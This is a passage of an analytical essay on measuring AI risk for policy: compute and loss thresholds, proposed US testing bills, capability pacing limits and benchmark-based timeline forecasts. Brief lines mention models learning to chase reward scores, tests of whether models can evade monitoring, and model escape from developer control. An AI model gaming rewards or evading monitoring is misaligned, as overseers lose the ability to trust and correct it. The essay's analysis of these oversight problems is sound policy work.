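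Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the thresholds while granting that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. It argues that compute is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

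The two sides disagree mainly about how many dangerous models the filter misses. A first filter can produce many false alarms but must miss few dangerous models, because later tests can correct only the false alarms. Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous, and the compute threshold selects 20 models, including four of the five. Evaluating the 16 safe models costs some money, but the later tests can clear them. If more efficient training then moves three of the four dangerous models below the threshold, even perfect tests will find only one dangerous model, because nobody tests the others.

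Kaplan's disclosure strongly supports Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers and weakens the case for California's threshold in particular, but it doesn't refute the idea of using compute as a filter. A lower threshold that regulators update often would still exclude most small projects. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25, a backup that California's definition lacks.

The same problem would affect an international agreement that relied on monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored computers may already be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. That is a guess about one model, and if efficiency improved sixfold each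 year, the amount of computation required would offer little protection for long.

### Limits based on pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 25% the loss is 1.39. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed average loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

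Unlike compute, loss reflects more efficient pre-training. It leaves out whatever a model learns afterwards, however, and Kaplan regards this as a serious weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the comparison with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
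| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also appeals to Goodhart's law, since developers could shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. That shift could also make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended task. Comparing companies would be difficult too because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the measurement.

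Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Manipulating all of these would be harder than manipulating one. But a rule would still have to specify what happens when the measures conflict, and a developer would have reason to emphasise whichever result looked safest.

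### Testing models before release

Four American proposals from late 2026, none of which is law, would rely more on testing the models themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes the fourth, a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

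| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release and limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval needed for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |

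Under any of these rules, a developer that wants to release a model benefits from low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. Government evaluators inside the company could see how hard its staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities. Outside organisations may have a commercial reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has suggested that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would weaken this pressure because an auditor would no longer need a company's goodwill to get its next contract.

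Anthropic's draft would require especially strong evidence before the government could act. According to Baker Botts, officials could act only if a model might soon and foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A benchmark score alone can't establish any of this. The draft doesn't include faster AI research among the grounds for blocking a model, although Anthropic's own framework lists automated research as one of four catastrophic risks.

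### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into improving them. Under a limit on growth, unlike a limit on level, a developer gains from a high score at the start as well as a low one at the end. Suppose the limit is 14 points a year on a capability index. A developer whose true level rises from 150 to 170 has broken the rule, but it can report a rise of exactly 14 by tuning the older model to score 153 and testing the newer one carelessly enough to get 167. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing both models themselves with equal effort.

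A limit on inputs would not rely on capability scores, but somebody would have to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work. Counting all of a company's computation would be hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. They prefer to exempt some safety work and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. More efficient methods would also weaken the limit. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could make rapid progress without increasing its training compute. The limit would be more effective if it also left less computation for the experiments that lead to better methods.

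Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period instead. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026) reports that developers might initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to develop further capabilities. Inspectors could check dates and internal access records far more easily than they could compare two models' intelligence. But the regulator would still need a test for "substantially more capable", and a developer could try to split one large improvement into several that each fall below the threshold.

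## How proxies shape forecasts of when risks arrive

Safeguards and laws take months or years to prepare, so governments and developers also want to know when a dangerous capability will arrive. Most forecasts start from a benchmark trend, because benchmarks provide the longest numerical record of AI progress. Errors in the benchmark therefore carry over to the predicted date.

### From a trend to a date

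A forecaster usually fits a line to past results, chooses a level that would mean danger, extends the line to that level, and adds time for whatever the benchmark leaves out. For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the calculation is

months to danger = doubling time × log₂(danger level / present horizon) + added time

Suppose danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a month, or 160 working hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. For tasks completed with 80% success, Naam gives starting points of 8.8 hours on benchmarks and 16 minutes in real work at OpenAI.

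| Present horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (benchmark) | 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| 16 minutes (real work) | 3.6 months | 9.2 | 33 |
| 16 minutes (real work) | 7 months | 9.2 | 65 |

These inputs are only illustrative. The 8.8 hours is a prediction from a capability index, METR measured its doubling time at a 50% success rate, and the danger level of 160 hours is arbitrary.

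If a benchmark always overstates ability by the same factor, the forecast is too early by a fixed amount. Here the factor is 33, which is about five doublings, or 18 months. A two- to tenfold gap seems more likely for well-defined research tasks, and would make the forecast only four to 12 months early. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling. The last row of the table shows what happens if real ability still follows METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months, and progress has sped up only on tasks that suit benchmarks.

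The danger level can be even less certain than the trend. One forecaster's 80% range for the horizon at which AI could take over coding ran from one month to 1,200 years. Going from the low end to the high end would take almost 14 doublings, or about five years at 4.5 months per doubling. Forecasters also have to choose a success rate. As Lewis points out, an AI that made scientific breakthroughs at any success rate would be transformative, so a forecast based on an 80% success rate could give too late a date.

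### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the reasoning behind that timing in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

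One of their methods extends METR's trend. Lifland gave more weight to the other, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The best AI score was about 0.6, and the forecasters defined saturation as 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, guessed that it would level off at around 2, and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

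They did not expect a model with that score to be a superhuman coder. They listed what it would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates:

| Remaining gap (median estimate in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
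| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation then turned these months into dates, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up research. The median was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

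Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for longer tasks and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. FutureSearch's total for those two gaps is about one month higher than Lifland's, while its total for the other five is 31 months higher. Nearly all of the disagreement about the gaps is therefore over things the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, FutureSearch noted that agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Real projects rarely provide a score to check, which is one reason FutureSearch allowed 18 months for that gap.

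*Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally that people are bad at judging which abilities a task needs and find new gaps once AI has closed the first ones. One reply is that chess is a fair warning, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover such surprises, though nobody can estimate it from data. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which gives FutureSearch's view, adds that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. All the forecasters settled on later dates than the method alone gave. Their final medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

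### How the dates moved

Two corrections changed the method's median forecast without any new evidence about AI systems. Within a month of publication, Lifland moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly by taking better account of diminishing returns to research. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In their example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. The error had shifted the median by about nine months.

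The group later switched to a new model and a new milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's measurements were growing faster. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

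By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially, then

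months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which would bring the automated coder in 21 months, in May 2028. The required level is less uncertain than with time horizons, but the present level is hard to measure. The forecast would be 33 months with a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's follow-up trial, and 13 months with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. In October, according to Infobae, informal polls of the staff produced estimates as high as 12, which would bring the automated coder within four months. METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

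METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement was too high. They mostly trusted the measurement, and unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect that 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", a system a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

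Their simpler extrapolations had this researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Relying so heavily on one figure is risky, because METR's estimate had a wide range and AI's share of the increase was a guess. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting after failing to update months earlier.

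### The forecasting record

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

More recent forecasts have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and the public. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

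The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Their two medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months in 2026 and then slow to one doubling about every two and a half to three years. Some of them may have expected progress to hit a limit. But Mythos is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, and even at the old seven-month pace, closing that gap would take less than ten months.

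*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. About a year later, Alpöge proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. This is consistent with a 60% forecast, but few people who expected such a result so soon would have asked about 2040.

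AI 2027 at first erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Forecasts of practical effects have often been too early, even when benchmark scores rose as soon as forecast or sooner. Language models passed the human score on a well-known reading test in 2018, years before they were useful for most office work. Models outscored biologists on written tests by mid-2025, but the laboratory trial with models from that period found no clear advantage for novices. The same cause may make forecasts of scores too late and forecasts of practical effects too early. Training on tasks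 like those in a popular benchmark raises scores faster than the earlier trend but improves other work less, so practical effects come later than the scores would lead forecasters to expect.

### Different people, different milestones

The 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

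News reports that quote "2050" usually leave out the assumption behind it. An expert who gave the median answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. That expert would still give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, which is early enough to matter for policy.

Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2026, and 91% of respondents expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about future progress. Anthropic's employees see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company and may gain financially if they are right. Their answers can't be compared directly with the expert survey, because an AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still perform poorly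 as a lawyer.

| Milestone | Who gave the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
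| Machines better than humans at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The 2023 figures come from a large survey discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. The estimates for the two milestones are 69 years apart, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains some of the gap, but its length suggests that wording affects the answers too. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

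Definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a harder milestone than the survey's AGI, but the group's date is about two decades earlier. New evidence explains little of this difference, because the group's dates were already much earlier than the experts' in August, before METR's report.

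People also disagree when they answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and share a model, but in August Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident that it would arrive by October 2070.

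### Is METR's trend safe to extend?

The case for extending the trend is that it has held up under many changes to the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

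An untested bias could still change the doubling time. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Witkin argues that outsiders take disproportionately long over long tasks, which would mean horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

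A steady trend can also hold only for the tasks it measures. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration on three metrics, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Some work, such as choosing a research direction, is harder to train for because success is slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. The programming trend gives too early a date for dangers that depend on such work, but it is a much better guide to dangers that depend on exploiting software flaws.

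The chart has also become a target. AI companies compete for the longest time horizon and investors watch the results, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important part of the original curve depended on only 14 tasks and that descriptions of METR's tasks were public. A developer could therefore distort the trend by ordering training material for similar tasks, without seeing the test. This isn't evidence that any company did so, and METR has since enlarged its task suite.

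METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause affects the forecast because growth that depends on ever higher spending slows when the money runs out, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make growth faster. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

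Even people who accept the past trend disagree about its shape. In 2025 Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, a 45% chance that each would be shorter than the last and a 10% chance that each would be longer, before counting any speed-up from automated research. Starting from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, these are the times needed to reach his required level of ten working years, or 20,000 hours:

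| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to reach ten-year tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 37 months |
| The same length | 73 months |
| 10% longer | 168 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. But after four doublings, this curve is only two and a half months ahead of one with a constant doubling time, and a few early or late model releases could hide that gap. Both curves can therefore fit past data well while their forecasts differ by three years.

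### When the benchmark stops moving

Saturation can distort a forecast in either direction. It causes a false alarm when people mistake a near-maximum score for mastery of the whole job. Anyone who had treated the predicted saturation of RE-Bench in 2026 as the arrival of a superhuman coder would have placed that arrival two to four years before Lifland's medians. The list of gaps is meant to prevent that mistake, but a headline about a perfect score is unlikely to mention it.

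Flat benchmark scores cause false reassurance when people take them as a slowdown in AI progress. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a model with a capability index of 150 should score 72%, one with 160 about 96%, and one with 170 about 99%. Each ten-point rise in the index is the same size, but the first adds 24 percentage points to the score and the second adds three. A chart of the scores alone would seem to show progress almost stopping. If errors in the answer key lowered the highest achievable score to 96%, the second improvement would barely show.

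In 2026, METR's older task suite could make progress appear either to stall or to explode. METR would not give precise estimates above 16 hours, so a chart of only its reliable figures would have levelled off however fast models improved. Someone who instead used the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, would have seen an explosion that might have come from a few lucky successes on the longest tasks.

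Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so anyone forecasting AI capabilities in the 2030s has to assume that the trend will continue on tests nobody has written yet. New tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Harder tests are still the best way to find out why scores on a benchmark have levelled off. If the leading models also stall on a harder test while scoring well below the maximum, progress on that kind of work may really have slowed, but if they keep improving there, the old scores levelled off only because the benchmark was saturated.
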